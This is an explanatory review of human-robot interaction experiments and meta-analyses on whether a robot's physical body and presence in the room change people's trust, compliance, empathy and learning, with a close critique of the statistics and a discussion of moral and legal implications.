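# Robots in the Room and Agents on Screens: What Experiments Show and Whether It Matters Morally or Legally

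## How the experiments separate a robot's body from its presence in the room

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people respond to robots and work with them. Since the early 2000s, its researchers have asked whether people treat a machine differently because it has a body, because that body is in the room with them, or for neither reason. They ask partly because an animated character on a monitor costs far less than a robot. Powers, Kiesler and colleagues open *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (2007) with an argument at a robotics workshop over whether such characters could replace robots in most research. Many studies already use videos, photographs and simulations instead of robots. If people react differently to these, much of what the field believes about robots is in doubt, as Esterwood, Guan and colleagues point out in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different*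 (2025). The answer also bears on whether a machine with a body should have a different moral or legal standing from a program without one.

### Three conditions and the differences between them

The experiments present machines to participants in three main ways. A copresent robot has a material body and is in the same room as the participant. A video-displayed robot also has a material body, but the participant sees it on a screen, often over a live link from a nearby room. A virtual agent is an animated character with no material body, shown on a screen or in virtual reality.

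Powers and colleagues used three versions of Pearl, a robot 53 inches tall, in one experiment with 113 people. Some participants sat opposite Pearl, others saw a life-size live projection of it from a different room, and the rest talked to an animated copy on either a monitor or the large projection screen. Each version asked about exercise, diet and flossing, and then about more awkward things, such as whether participants had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings.

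Physical embodiment here means having a material body, wherever that body is. Physical presence means that the body is in the same room as the person. The table shows whether each condition has embodiment and presence. It also gives two invented sets of results in which participants rate their trust in the machine from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Material body | In the room | Trust, case A | Trust, case B |
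|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresent robot | yes | yes | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Video-displayed robot | yes | no | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Virtual agent | no | no | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Copresent minus video gives the effect of presence, because only the robot's location changes. That effect is 0.6 points in case A and 0.1 in case B. Video minus virtual agent gives the effect of embodiment, because both are on a screen but only the robot has a body. That effect is 0.1 in case A and 0.6 in case B. Copresent minus virtual agent is 0.7 in both cases, so an experiment with only those two conditions could not tell the cases apart. Two-condition designs are the norm. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviewed 65 experiments, 50 of which compared only two kinds of embodiment.

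Small samples make the estimated presence effect even less certain. Suppose each group in case A had 20 people whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2. The 95% confidence interval for the presence effect would then run from about −0.2 to 1.4, which includes zero. Of the experiments that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 24 had fewer than 30 participants in total.

The design also lacks a fourth condition, a machine that has no material body but is in the room. Nothing quite fits that description, though augmented reality comes closest. The difference between the video and virtual-agent conditions therefore measures what a body adds when people see it on a screen. A body might add more when it is in the room with them, but these three conditions can't show whether it does, however large the sample.

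Data from the Pearl experiment look like case B. Participants typed an average of 15.7 words about their own bad behaviour to the copresent robot, 16.3 to the video-displayed robot, 22.6 to the projected agent and 28.6 to the agent on the monitor. The robot's presence in the room changed the average by less than one word, but having a body lowered it by at least six.

Kidd and Breazeal reached a similar view in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (2004), using two experiments. In the first, 32 people moved coloured blocks at the request of a robot, an animated copy of it and a human, and rated the robot as more enjoyable, credible and informative than the copy. The copy might have scored lower because it seemed real but absent, or because it seemed unreal. In the second, 82 people dealt with a robot either across a table or on a television, and their ratings did not differ significantly.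 Kidd and Breazeal concluded that the robot's advantage came from being a real physical thing, wherever it was. (Their abstract credits its "physical presence", by which they mean roughly what this terminology calls embodiment.) The inference is shaky because the second robot, unlike the first, had a face and could lean forward, and the second experiment had no animated character. A non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two things are equal. In *The benefit of being physically present* (2015), Li surveyed 33 experiments and drew the opposite conclusion, that presence matters and embodiment does not.

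### The embodiment hypothesis

Wainer, Feil-Seifer and Shell (2006) set out to test whether "physical embodiment has a measurable effect on performance and perception of social interactions". Participants worked on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in the company of a robot or a simulation of one. The researchers compared a physical robot with a simulated one and, separately, a robot in the room with a remote one. The pilot had only 12 participants, and a follow-up by the same researchers, with better measures of puzzle performance, had 21.

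Later writers have distinguished body from presence less strictly. Deng and colleagues quote the 2006 wording but elsewhere restate the hypothesis as a claim about a robot's physical presence. Esterwood and colleagues compare robots in the room with a single category of videos and simulations. On a strict reading, only a comparison between a robot on video and a virtual agent tests whether a body matters. People could respond very differently to a copresent robot and a virtual agent even if the body had no effect by itself.

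In human-robot interaction, the embodiment hypothesis concerns how people react to a robot's body. Cognitive science has a hypothesis of the same name, which holds that a thinker's own bodily experience shapes how that thinker perceives and reasons. Esterwood and colleagues trace it to the philosophers Maurice Merleau-Ponty and George Lakoff. Some roboticists go further and hold that intelligence requires a body. The hypothesis in either field could be true without the other, so finding that people like copresent robots better does not support the view that a machine needs a body to think.

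### Questionnaires and behaviour

Deng and colleagues sort the measures into self-reported and observed. Self-reported measures come from questionnaires and interviews, usually after the interaction. Observed measures include where people look, how long they stay, how many errors they make, and how their bodies respond.

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Powers and colleagues used a five-item trustworthiness scale with a Cronbach's alpha of .83. Alpha approaches 1 as people's answers to the different items agree more closely, but a high alpha doesn't establish that the items measure trust. Deng and colleagues complain that the field still lacks properly validated scales.

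Compliance is a behavioural measure of whether a person does what the agent asks. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) in which the agent asked people to throw books in the trash. Powers and colleagues measured two forms of influence, the second of which required slightly more of participants. They noted whether participants told the robot that they would exercise, floss and eat salads in the coming week, and then they put out a bowl of candy bars and health bars and counted what had been taken.

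Empathy is harder to measure. A researcher can ask people how sorry they felt for a machine, record a bodily response such as sweating, or watch whether they hesitate to hit it or switch it off. But people may hesitate because they feel for the robot or because they don't want to break expensive equipment, and only the first reason has a close equivalent for a character on a screen.

Researchers nearly always measure social presence, the feeling of being with another social being, by questionnaire. Esterwood and colleagues found that all but one of the studies in their social presence analysis used self-report, and that no single scale was dominant. Some of the items come close to measuring the experimental manipulation itself. The scale in the Pearl experiment included an item about being in the "same place", and a participant who is in the same place as the robot has a good reason to agree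 that has little to do with social feeling.

Questionnaire answers and behaviour can disagree within a single experiment. Participants in the Pearl experiment had the most positive attitudes towards the copresent robot, yet they spent almost exactly as long with the video-displayed one (13.7 minutes against 13.8). Deng and colleagues cite a study by Segura and colleagues (2012) in which people chose to interact with a physical robot more often than with its virtual version, but their ratings of the two did not reflect that choice. People answering questionnaires may be polite or guess what the researcher wants to hear. Behaviour is less open to these biases, but it has many causes. A person may talk less to a robot out of respect, unease or difficulty understanding its speech.

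### The hidden operator

For most of this period, few laboratories had a robot that could hold a conversation. Researchers instead used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person, the wizard, controls the robot's speech and movements while the participant believes the robot is acting by itself. In *WoZ4U*, Rietz, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) trace the method to research on computer interfaces, where it let people try out systems more intelligent than anyone could yet build.

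The Wizard of Oz method suits comparisons of presence because one wizard with one script can drive the robot in every condition. Kidd and Breazeal used a recorded voice and preset timings for this reason. With a looser script, a wizard who knows that the participant is facing a real robot may answer a little faster or more warmly, and the difference would look like an effect of presence. In a review of 54 Wizard of Oz experiments from 2001 to 2011, Riek found that 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's errors and 5.4% reported training the wizard. About 91% limited what the wizard could make the robot do, but only 11% limited what the wizard could recognise in the participant's behaviour.

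Thill (2026), in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, objects that the wizard, the person controlling the robot, was meant to be temporary. Developers were supposed to replace the person with code piece by piece, checking that the system still worked, but robot researchers now mostly leave the person in. On that view, many of the experiments measure reactions to human intelligence inside a robot's shell. This weakens comparisons between conditions less than it weakens predictions about robots that run by themselves, because the same human intelligence is present in both conditions.

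Language models can now supply the conversation, which removes the hidden person but makes it harder to give every participant the same exchange. The newer studies also still vary too much to pool easily. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots driven by language models and found that set-ups, methods and measures varied widely. The review also counts characters in virtual and augmented reality as embodied, so some of its "robots" are virtual agents in the sense used here.

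### What else changes when the robot is in the room

Even with one program in control of a robot and its animated twin, McDonnell and Mutlu (2021), in *Appearance*, warn that the two may behave quite differently to the eye, because motors limit speed and make noise. Several other things tend to change along with presence:

- Size. Pearl's head was 8 inches wide, the animated head on the monitor 4.5 inches, and the projected "life-size" animated head 13 inches. Distance complicates this further. The monitor was so much closer that the small head filled a wider angle of the participant's view (about 12 degrees) than the real one did (about 10).
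- Viewing angle. A camera fixes one viewpoint and flattens depth, which makes it harder to tell what a robot is looking at. Kidd and Breazeal's second robot could lean across the table towards people, while on the television it only appeared to.
- Novelty. Everyone has used a screen and few participants have met a robot. Most of the studies are short, and Deng and colleagues argue that first impressions count for most in short encounters and fade as people learn what the machine can do.
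- Sound, including motor noise and whether the voice comes from the body or from a loudspeaker.
- The chance of touch. Nobody has to touch the robot for this to matter; it is enough that they could, or that it could bump into them.
- The experimenter's visible investment. A costly machine suggests that somebody cares how the session goes. Psychologists use the term "evaluation apprehension" for the worry about being judged that other people's presence brings on, and Powers and colleagues expected a robot to have the same effect. It might do so by itself, or by reminding participants of the researchers behind it.

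Whether all these differences count as confounds depends on the question. A clinic choosing between a robot and a tablet gets the robot's size, noise and novelty along with its presence, and can reasonably care about the total effect. Anyone who claims that presence itself changes people has to hold the other differences constant, and it isn't obvious how much of presence would remain, since depth and the chance of touch are arguably part of being in a room with something. Kidd and Breazeal's first experiment went a long way toward holding them constant by letting participants see only each character's eyes, through a slot of about 3 by 7 inches. This made the comparison cleaner, but a pair of eyes in a slot is not much like any robot people will meet.

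### Three claims that are easy to run together

One claim is that physical presence changes how people react. This is about averages, and copresent minus video tests it directly.

A further claim is that these reactions reveal something about the machine, for instance that it can suffer, or that it has moral status, meaning that people owe it consideration for its own sake. If people feel sorrier for a copresent robot than for the same robot on video, that difference can't support the claim, because the robot is the same in both conditions. Comparing a robot on video with a virtual agent is designed to vary the body, but the same program or hidden person may be running both. A difference in reactions would show that people respond to bodies, but it would still take an argument to show that a body is a good sign of anything that matters morally.

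The last claim is that people's reactions justify treating robots and virtual agents differently in morals or law. This could be true even if the reactions reveal nothing about the machine. For example, a legislator might want stricter rules for physically present robots simply because people comply with their requests more readily. That argument would rest on people's interests and a judgement about how much influence is too much.

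## The case that physical presence changes trust, compliance and empathy

### Throwing away books because a robot asks

*The effect of presence on human-robot interaction* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2008) tested presence directly by comparing a humanoid robot in the room with the same robot on a live video feed. Participants moved books around with the robot. Each task covered one aspect of social behaviour: greeting, cooperation, trust or personal space. A fuller account followed in 2011.

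People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it whether it was in the room or on video. When the robot made an odd request, which Deng and colleagues describe as throwing books into the trash, participants were more likely to comply if the robot was in the room. They also gave the physically present robot more personal space and rated their interaction with it more positively in a questionnaire.

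Greeting and cooperation may have been too easy to show a difference. If nearly everyone moves a book when a robot asks, physical presence can barely raise compliance. More people are undecided about an odd request, so a little extra pressure can change what they do. If so, presence matters mainly when people have some reason to refuse.

In a third condition, Bainbridge and colleagues added three-dimensional information to the video to make the robot's gestures unambiguous. A flat picture can make it hard to tell what a robot is pointing at, and someone unsure whether it means the trash can may hesitate out of confusion. People still complied more with the physically present robot and gave it more space, so unclear gestures probably don't explain the result, although size, sound and novelty still could.

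The personal-space result is harder to interpret as a social reaction. Only a robot in the room can bump into people, so even someone who saw it as just a moving object would have walked around it.

It is also unclear whether the odd request measured trust, as the researchers intended. A participant might throw the books in the trash because they trust the robot and assume it has a good reason for the request. But they might also think the request is silly and obey because the robot seems to be in charge, or work out that the books are props and that the experimenter wants to see whether they will go along. Presence could plausibly increase any of these motives, including the last, since a robot in the room makes the experimenter's preparations more obvious.

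A better test would make refusal easy and hide that anyone is still measuring. *A Matter of Height* (2025) describes such a procedure, using a definition of compliance that includes the option to refuse. The researchers told participants that the experiment was over. While the participants waited for their course credit, a robot came in carrying a tablet that invited them to fill out a 300-question questionnaire, and the researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer. They were comparing a tall robot with a short one, so their results aren't evidence about the effect of physical presence. But people who think an experiment is over have much less reason to guess what it is about.

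Other early experiments give less support to the idea that a robot's physical presence makes it more persuasive. Powers and colleagues describe a study by Yamato and colleagues (2001) in which a small rabbit robot or an animated rabbit recommended names for colours. Participants felt closer to the robot, but the animated rabbit had more influence on their choices.

In the experiment with Pearl, a robot that interviewed people about their health, participants showed a slight tendency to promise more healthy behaviour to the physically present robot than to the one shown on video (p = .08), but the calories they then ate in candy bars did not differ. A 2008 paper by the same four researchers is sometimes cited as finding that people who took advice from the physically present robot were more likely to choose a healthy snack. The evidence on eating is therefore inconsistent at best.

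### Trusting a robot and learning from it

The Pearl experiment provides better evidence about trust because participants rated the machine on several traits after talking to it. The table shows some of the average ratings, where higher numbers mean more of the trait.

| Rating | Agent on monitor | Projected agent | Video-displayed robot | Copresent robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |
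| Competent | 4.70 | 4.69 | 5.05 | 5.34 |
| Responsive | 4.12 | 4.08 | 4.37 | 4.91 |
| Respectful | 5.12 | 5.04 | 5.22 | 5.77 |
| Lifelike | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Helpful, useful and enjoyable to talk to | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The copresent robot scored highest on every personality trait. Powers and colleagues tested the traits together to reduce the risk of finding differences by chance, and the copresent robot scored significantly higher than the video-displayed one. This difference is an effect of presence, whereas disclosure in the same experiment depended on having a body and hardly on being in the room.

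The evidence for trustworthiness alone is weaker. The copresent robot scored 0.29 points higher than the video-displayed robot, and the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.73. It scored 0.69 points higher than the agent on the monitor, with an interval from about 0.14 to 1.24. So people probably trusted the robot in the room more than the small animated head on the monitor, but it is uncertain how much of that difference came from the robot's physical presence.

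The participants who gave Pearl its highest trust ratings were also in the group that told it least about their own bad behaviour. If trusting someone means being willing to confide in them, the ratings suggest more trust and the lack of disclosure suggests less. Powers and colleagues attribute the reticence to worry about being judged, which people can feel even with someone they think well of.

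People also remembered less when the robot was in the room. During the interview, Pearl listed ways to keep the mind active: crossword puzzles, arithmetic, games like chess, and reading for pleasure. Participants later recalled an average of 2.5 of these after talking to an agent, 2.0 after talking to the video-displayed robot, and 1.4 after talking to the robot in the room. The difference between the two robot conditions was statistically significant (p < .01), although multiple-choice questions showed no difference in memory. Powers and colleagues suggest that the copresent robot was entertaining enough to distract people from what it said. A few participants, especially in the copresent condition, weren't fluent in English and struggled with the synthetic voice. The researchers adjusted for how well people said they had understood it, which should remove some of that problem but perhaps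 not all.

On a different task, a robot's presence seemed to help people learn. Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues (2012), in *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, gave 100 people four logic puzzles in which they had to work out which squares of a grid to shade. There were about 20 people in each of five conditions:

- no lessons
- randomly chosen lessons from a copresent robot
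- personalised lessons from a voice alone
- personalised lessons from the robot on video
- personalised lessons from the copresent robot

The robot was Keepon, a small yellow machine shaped like a snowman. The fourth puzzle was the first one rotated by 90 degrees, which apparently nobody noticed, so the change in solving time showed how much each person had learned. People who got personalised lessons from the robot in the room improved by an average of 5.8 minutes, against 3.9 with the video and 3.4 with the voice. When the robot in the room gave randomly chosen lessons, people took 10.3 minutes to solve the last puzzle, compared with 7.6 when its lessons were personalised, so its presence was not enough without useful advice.

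Leyzberg and colleagues report p = .03 for the difference between the physically present and video tutors on the last puzzle, but an ordinary t test on their published averages and standard deviations gives p of about .2. The same test on the improvement scores gives about .05, close to the reported .048. The learning gain therefore has some support, but less than two separate significant results would provide.

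Participants' ratings of how well they had understood the lessons did not differ between conditions. Leyzberg and colleagues consider the possibility that people take a physical robot's advice more seriously because it has more authority. That would fit the discarded books too, and would help reconcile the learning gain with the poor recall in the Pearl experiment, since the puzzle-solvers could use each lesson immediately, while Pearl's listeners only had to remember a list. But nobody measured authority in either experiment, and novelty or a feeling of being watched might explain the faster solving just as well.

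Other results on trust are mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of robots that adapt to individual users, cites healthcare research in which people trusted a robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more. It also cites studies in which trust ratings for a robot did not differ from those for its virtual counterpart or for a smart speaker.

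### Feeling sorry for a robot

Most of the experiments on trust and compliance involve a robot that asks people to do something. To study empathy, researchers have to make something bad happen to the robot. For *A Simulated Robot versus a Real Robot* (2015), Seo worked with an artist and two psychology graduates on a story in which this happens. Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues presented the experiment at a conference the same year, in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*

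Each participant sat alone with NAO, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, solving a Sudoku and making small talk. During the session, the robot began to malfunction, expressed fear of losing its memory, and then lost its memory. Afterwards, participants rated 24 adjectives from 1 to 5 to describe what they felt, giving an empathy score between 24 and 120.

In a study of 39 participants, Seo ran this story with a robot in the room, with an animated copy on a screen, and in mixed reality, where participants looked through a device that made the animated robot appear to stand on the real table.

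| Condition | People | Mean empathy score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresent robot | 12 | 66 | 16 |
| Mixed reality | 13 | 56 | 11 |
| On screen | 14 | 55 | 7 |

Scores differed significantly across the three versions (F(2,36) = 3.43, p < .05), and the copresent robot also differed significantly from each animated version. But the groups were very small, and scores varied far more in the copresent group than in the others. After adjusting for this unequal variance, the 95% confidence interval for the copresent robot's 11-point lead over the on-screen version runs from about 0 to 22 points, and the interval for its lead over the mixed-reality version includes zero.

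Another problem is that the copresent group was probably reused from an earlier test. Before comparing the three versions, Seo checked that the story worked. Twelve people saw the full story with a physical robot, and another 12 saw a version in which nothing bad happened. Those who saw the full story had a mean of 66, a standard deviation of 16 and a standard error of 4.55. The 12 people in the copresent condition of the main comparison have exactly the same three figures. Seo describes the main comparison as another study, but two different groups would be very unlikely to match to the second decimal place.

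Reusing a group is not necessarily wrong, but it would make the evidence weaker than it looks, because the same 12 scores would support both the claim that the story evokes empathy and the claim that a physical robot evokes more of it. If those 12 people happened to be unusually empathetic, both claims would be exaggerated. They would probably also have taken part before the others, in which case participants were not randomly assigned to a physical or an animated robot.

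The mixed-reality condition comes close to the missing fourth condition, a machine in the room without a body. Making the animated robot appear on the table raised the average score by one point over the ordinary screen, a difference far from statistically significant. If a larger experiment found the same, it would suggest that a robot has to be in the room, not just appear to be, to get the extra empathy. But with groups of 13 and 14 people, this experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

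Seo also noticed that the animated robots, which lost their memory, got about the same empathy scores as the physical robot to which nothing bad had happened (a mean of 55). The memory loss may not have made participants feel any more empathy for the animated robots. Seo leaves this question to a separate study, which seems right because the comparison was an afterthought.

The animated robots also made no motor noise and took up less of the participant's view. Seo doubts that these differences explain the result. The experiment didn't include a physical robot shown on video, so it can't separate the effect of a robot being in the room from the effect of it having a physical body.

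Experiments with children have the same limitation. Andriella and colleagues report that Kwak and colleagues (2013) found children significantly more empathetic towards a physical robot than towards its on-screen counterpart.

### Counting results across experiments

These experiments are small, so much of the case for presence depends on whether the same result keeps appearing. Deng and colleagues sorted the results of the 65 experiments they reviewed by whether they favoured the more strongly embodied machine, usually a physical robot compared with something on a screen. They classed 63.1% of the results as solely positive, 15.4% as mixed but positive overall, and 15.4% as neutral. The remaining 6.1%, from four experiments, were negative or mostly negative. The count shows the direction of each result but not its size. It also includes the book experiment, so it isn't independent support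 for that result.

People's opinions of the machine favoured physical robots in 43 of the 57 experiments that measured those opinions. For performance on a task, 37 results were positive, 12 neutral and 3 negative. (Deng and colleagues give the total as 57, but these results add up to 52, and the 71.15% they report as positive is 37 out of 52.) Deng and colleagues suspect that a body changes what people think of a robot more than it changes how well people do their own work.

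The robot's role may also matter. Among experiments where people carried out physical actions, a body improved performance when the robot acted as a superior or a subordinate, but made no difference when it acted as a peer. One of the experiments that found no difference used a robot that led older adults through chair exercises. The pattern would fit the idea that presence works partly through authority, though that doesn't explain why a body also helped when the robot was a subordinate. Deng and colleagues found the pattern by looking at the results afterwards.

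Li's survey of 33 experiments tried to separate the effects of physical presence from those of embodiment. Li assessed the direction of the effects qualitatively, although people often call the survey a meta-analysis. Copresent robots were more persuasive and were viewed more positively than either the same robot on video or a virtual version of it. People also performed better with a copresent robot than with one on video. But people did not respond differently to a robot and a virtual agent when both were on a screen, so Li attributed the effects to presence rather than embodiment.

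A later experiment, *Does the Goal Matter?* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021), compared all three conditions with better controls than most. It used Furhat, a robot head whose animated face is projected onto a mask from the inside. The virtual agent had the same face, the images on the screen matched the size of the real head, and the robot's expressions made no noise. All 45 participants saw every version, so the researchers could compare each person's reactions across versions.

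On a five-point scale of anthropomorphism, or how human the machine seemed, the copresent robot averaged 3.10, the video-displayed robot 2.67 and the virtual agent 2.53. The copresent robot scored significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Likability ratings followed the same pattern. This is what Li's conclusion predicts, and neither size nor motor noise can explain it.

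Despite their ratings, participants copied the copresent robot's expressions least. Perugia and colleagues had expected them to copy it most, because people tend to copy the expressions of others whom they like. According to software that tracked facial muscles, participants copied the video-displayed robot 66% of the time, the virtual agent 56% and the copresent robot 53% in the first second after an expression began. The researchers suggest that participants were trying to identify emotions, and that a likeable robot in the room distracted them from the task. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data, but Powers and colleagues gave a similar one for why people forgot so much of what Pearl told them.

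## The case that physical presence makes no consistent difference

Li counted how many results favoured physical robots, however small the difference, as did Deng and colleagues. A meta-analysis instead averages the sizes of the effects and estimates how uncertain that average is. Esterwood and colleagues did this for three measures central to the embodiment hypothesis and found no significant difference on any of them between robots in the room and robots on screens or in virtual reality.

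### Averaging the effects

Esterwood and colleagues found 77 relevant publications and sorted their outcomes into 16 groups. They analysed three of these groups: anthropomorphism, social presence and engagement (a person's wish to keep interacting with the robot during a task). A study qualified if it compared a robot in the room with a video, simulation or virtual-reality version of it on the same outcome. Only 12 studies had enough data on anthropomorphism, 12 on social presence and 10 on engagement.

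Esterwood and colleagues excluded studies in which the two robots were drastically different or nobody interacted with the robot directly. They also excluded studies focused on telepresence robots, a term that usually means machines that a distant person drives around and speaks through. Li uses "telepresent robot" for any robot on video, but Esterwood and colleagues presumably meant the usual sense, since they count videos among the substitutes they were interested in.

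Each effect is a correlation, r, between the kind of robot people met and the resulting scores. If the two groups are the same size, 2r/√(1 − r²) converts r into a difference measured in standard deviations, which is easier to picture.

| Measure | Studies | People | Average r (95% interval) | In standard deviations | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.15) | −0.02 (−0.37 to 0.30) | 64% |
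| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 (−0.41 to 0.16) | −0.24 (−0.90 to 0.32) | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.04) | −0.39 (−0.90 to 0.08) | 75% |
| Social presence, screens only | 7 | 302 | −0.25 (−0.57 to 0.04) | −0.52 (−1.39 to 0.08) | 77% |

I² estimates how much of the variation between studies is beyond what chance would produce, and these values are high. For social presence, the studies' correlations had a variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. With that much spread around an average of −0.12, some individual studies must have found large effects, and probably not all in the same direction. (Three of the published test statistics for heterogeneity fit these percentages only if their decimal points have slipped.)

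The article doesn't make clear whether a negative correlation means higher scores for the robot in the room or for its substitute. Esterwood and colleagues write of "the impact of using a non-physical representation", which suggests that a negative number means lower scores for the substitute. All three averages would then favour the robot in the room. With the opposite coding, people would have felt about half a standard deviation more social presence with robots on screens, which would be surprising given the earlier experiments. The first reading is therefore more plausible.

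The averages leave out some outlying studies. Esterwood and colleagues removed the Pearl experiment, in which people rated the copresent robot much more lifelike than the agent on the monitor, from the anthropomorphism analysis. They also removed three of the 12 studies of social presence, including the 2008 paper by the Pearl researchers. They report that putting the outliers back did not significantly change the results. Removing outliers stops one odd study from dominating an average, but it is less helpful for finding out why the results vary so much.

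Compliance and empathy are not among the three outcomes either. The article doesn't cite the book experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, whose main result could not have entered these averages anyway. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't contradict the claim that people are more likely to do what a robot asks when it is physically present.

A later, broader preprint, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, pools 30 studies with 1,944 participants on acceptance, which includes trust, attitudes, enjoyment, anxiety and whether people use the robot. The overall average correlation, from 25 studies, was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16, or about −0.04 to 0.32 in standard deviations. (The abstract labels the correlation r², but a square can't be negative, so it must be r.) The average for trust was not significant, and the averages for the separate parts of acceptance ranged from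 −0.13 to 0.16. The preprint is better evidence than the 2025 article against a large average effect, because its interval is much narrower.

### Why a count and an average can disagree

Suppose eight experiments each find a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in favour of the physically present robot, and two each find a difference of 0.5 against it. Eight of the ten experiments favour the robot, but if they are all equally large, the average effect is 0.02 standard deviations against it.

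Counting effects can also mean counting one experiment several times. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, Li's comparison of copresent and video-displayed robots drew on 39 effects from only 12 studies. Of these effects, 79% favoured the copresent robot and 10% the video. If the people who met the copresent robot in one study happened to be unusually friendly, that study could add three or four effects in favour of presence.

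Small samples make selective reporting more misleading. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.2, fewer than one experiment in ten would find a significant result, and those that did would exaggerate the difference at least threefold. If researchers mostly published or emphasised their significant results, the literature would then show a series of large effects favouring the robot. But someone who counted only the significant results from a complete set of such experiments would conclude that there was no difference.

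Averaging studies doesn't remove this bias, because the average can include only results that researchers report. But researchers can use Egger's test to check whether the smaller studies report larger effects. Esterwood and colleagues found no sign of this, although a test on nine or 11 studies could easily miss it.

An earlier meta-analysis, Liang and Nejat's *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* (2022), did find a clear advantage for presence. It pooled 14 studies that compared a robot in the room with a robot shown on video, so its average concerns presence rather than embodiment. All the robots helped people with health, wellbeing or mental tasks, defined broadly enough to include the book experiment, the Pearl interview and the Keepon puzzle lessons. The average difference was 0.76 standard deviations in favour of the robot in the room, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.15.

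That interval lies entirely above the one for acceptance, so different methods of summarising can't fully explain the difference. The outcomes also differ, because Liang and Nejat included task performance and compliance. But their average is probably too high as well. Egger's test showed that smaller studies tended to have larger effects (p = .002), and I² was 97.4%. In one subgroup, two studies of how much people enjoyed the interaction had an average effect of 3.55 standard deviations. The scores of two groups that far apart would hardly overlap, so an error in the data or the conversion seems likelier than a real effect that large.

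The studies that Liang and Nejat describe had mixed results on compliance. In one, 60 students answered questions about shapes and then heard a robot's opinion of their answers. They changed their answers more often when the robot was in the room, which gives the book experiment some support. In another, a robot coached people who were searching radar images for targets, and its physical presence made no significant difference to compliance. The largest study, which also had the setting most like ordinary life, involved 7,685 people in a shopping mall, where a robot greeted them, chatted and asked to take their photographs. The physically present robot did better than its version on an LED screen on measures of proactivity, reactivity and commitment, but not on compliance.

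### What a null result leaves open

To show that two conditions are equivalent, rather than just not significantly different, researchers have to decide how large a difference would still be too small to matter, then find that the plausible range lies within that limit. If the limit were 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect in psychology, none of the intervals above would fit. Acceptance comes closest, with an interval that exceeds the limit at only one end, by about 0.12.

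Social presence on screens is the clearest example of the problem. The average of −0.25 equals about half a standard deviation. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, that would be about 0.6 points, the same as the presence effect in the invented case A. If negative values favour the copresent robot, roughly 70% of the people who met it would rate it above the average for the robot on a screen. On that reading, the interval runs from an advantage of nearly 1.4 standard deviations for the copresent robot to a tiny disadvantage. These seven studies can't rule out zero effect, but they are poor grounds for concluding that a screen will do just as well.

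The type of measure may matter too. In a follow-up to their 2021 meta-analysis, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found that embodiment mattered for objective outcomes, such as behaviour, but not for subjective ones. Esterwood and colleagues see their engagement results as contradicting this, because neither objective nor subjective measures showed a significant effect. But the average effect in the five studies with objective measures was −0.17, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.26, which is too wide to be strong evidence against that finding.

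Roesler and colleagues also asked a different question. They studied the effects of human-like design, and whether these depend on people meeting a physical robot or a depiction of one. If a human-like face made people work faster with a copresent robot but not with a robot on video, embodiment would change the effect of the face, but a robot without a face might still do equally well in both conditions. Their finding therefore can't simply be treated as an average effect of presence on behaviour.

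### Two experiments that found no difference

For *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) had sixty people read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money problems. Participants then talked about her with either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or a chatbot that spoke aloud from a laptop. Both ran on GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to sound empathetic in half the conversations and neutral in the others, then asked participants how many hours they would volunteer to help Katie.

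| Agent | Empathetic tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3.4 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Chatbot | 4.6 hours | 3.0 hours |

Combining the two tones gives 3.7 hours for the robot and 3.8 for the chatbot. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 1.4 hours either way, so the robot could still have had a moderate effect. Ratings of trust, likeability and social presence did not differ significantly either. Darwesh and colleagues report 26 degrees of freedom for their tests, although 60 participants should give 56. The result for hours is still far from significant when recalculated from the published figures.

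This experiment is a weak test of empathy. Participants rated the neutral agents as slightly more empathetic than the ones meant to sound empathetic, so the change of tone evidently didn't come across. Some participants also complained that the conversations went in circles. Everyone had read Katie's story beforehand, which may have settled how much they wanted to help. Seo and colleagues measured how sorry people felt for the robot, and people could easily feel sorrier for a robot in front of them without becoming more generous to somebody else.

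In *Comparing Robot Embodiments in a Guided Discovery Learning Interaction with Children*, Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme tested whether a robot's physical presence helps children learn. Children aged about eight sorted pictures of aliens onto two planets on a touchscreen, while a NAO robot or an animated copy of it on a large monitor gave hints. The rule was that aliens with yellow legs belonged on the purple planet. Twenty-six children took a 12-question test before and after the lesson. Those with the physical robot improved by 1.71 points on average and those with the animated one by 2.42, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .61).

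The published figures imply an interval for that difference from about 3.5 points in favour of the animated robot to 2.1 in favour of the physical one. The average gain for all the children was about two points, so the experiment could not rule out that a robot's presence adds as much as the whole lesson did on average.

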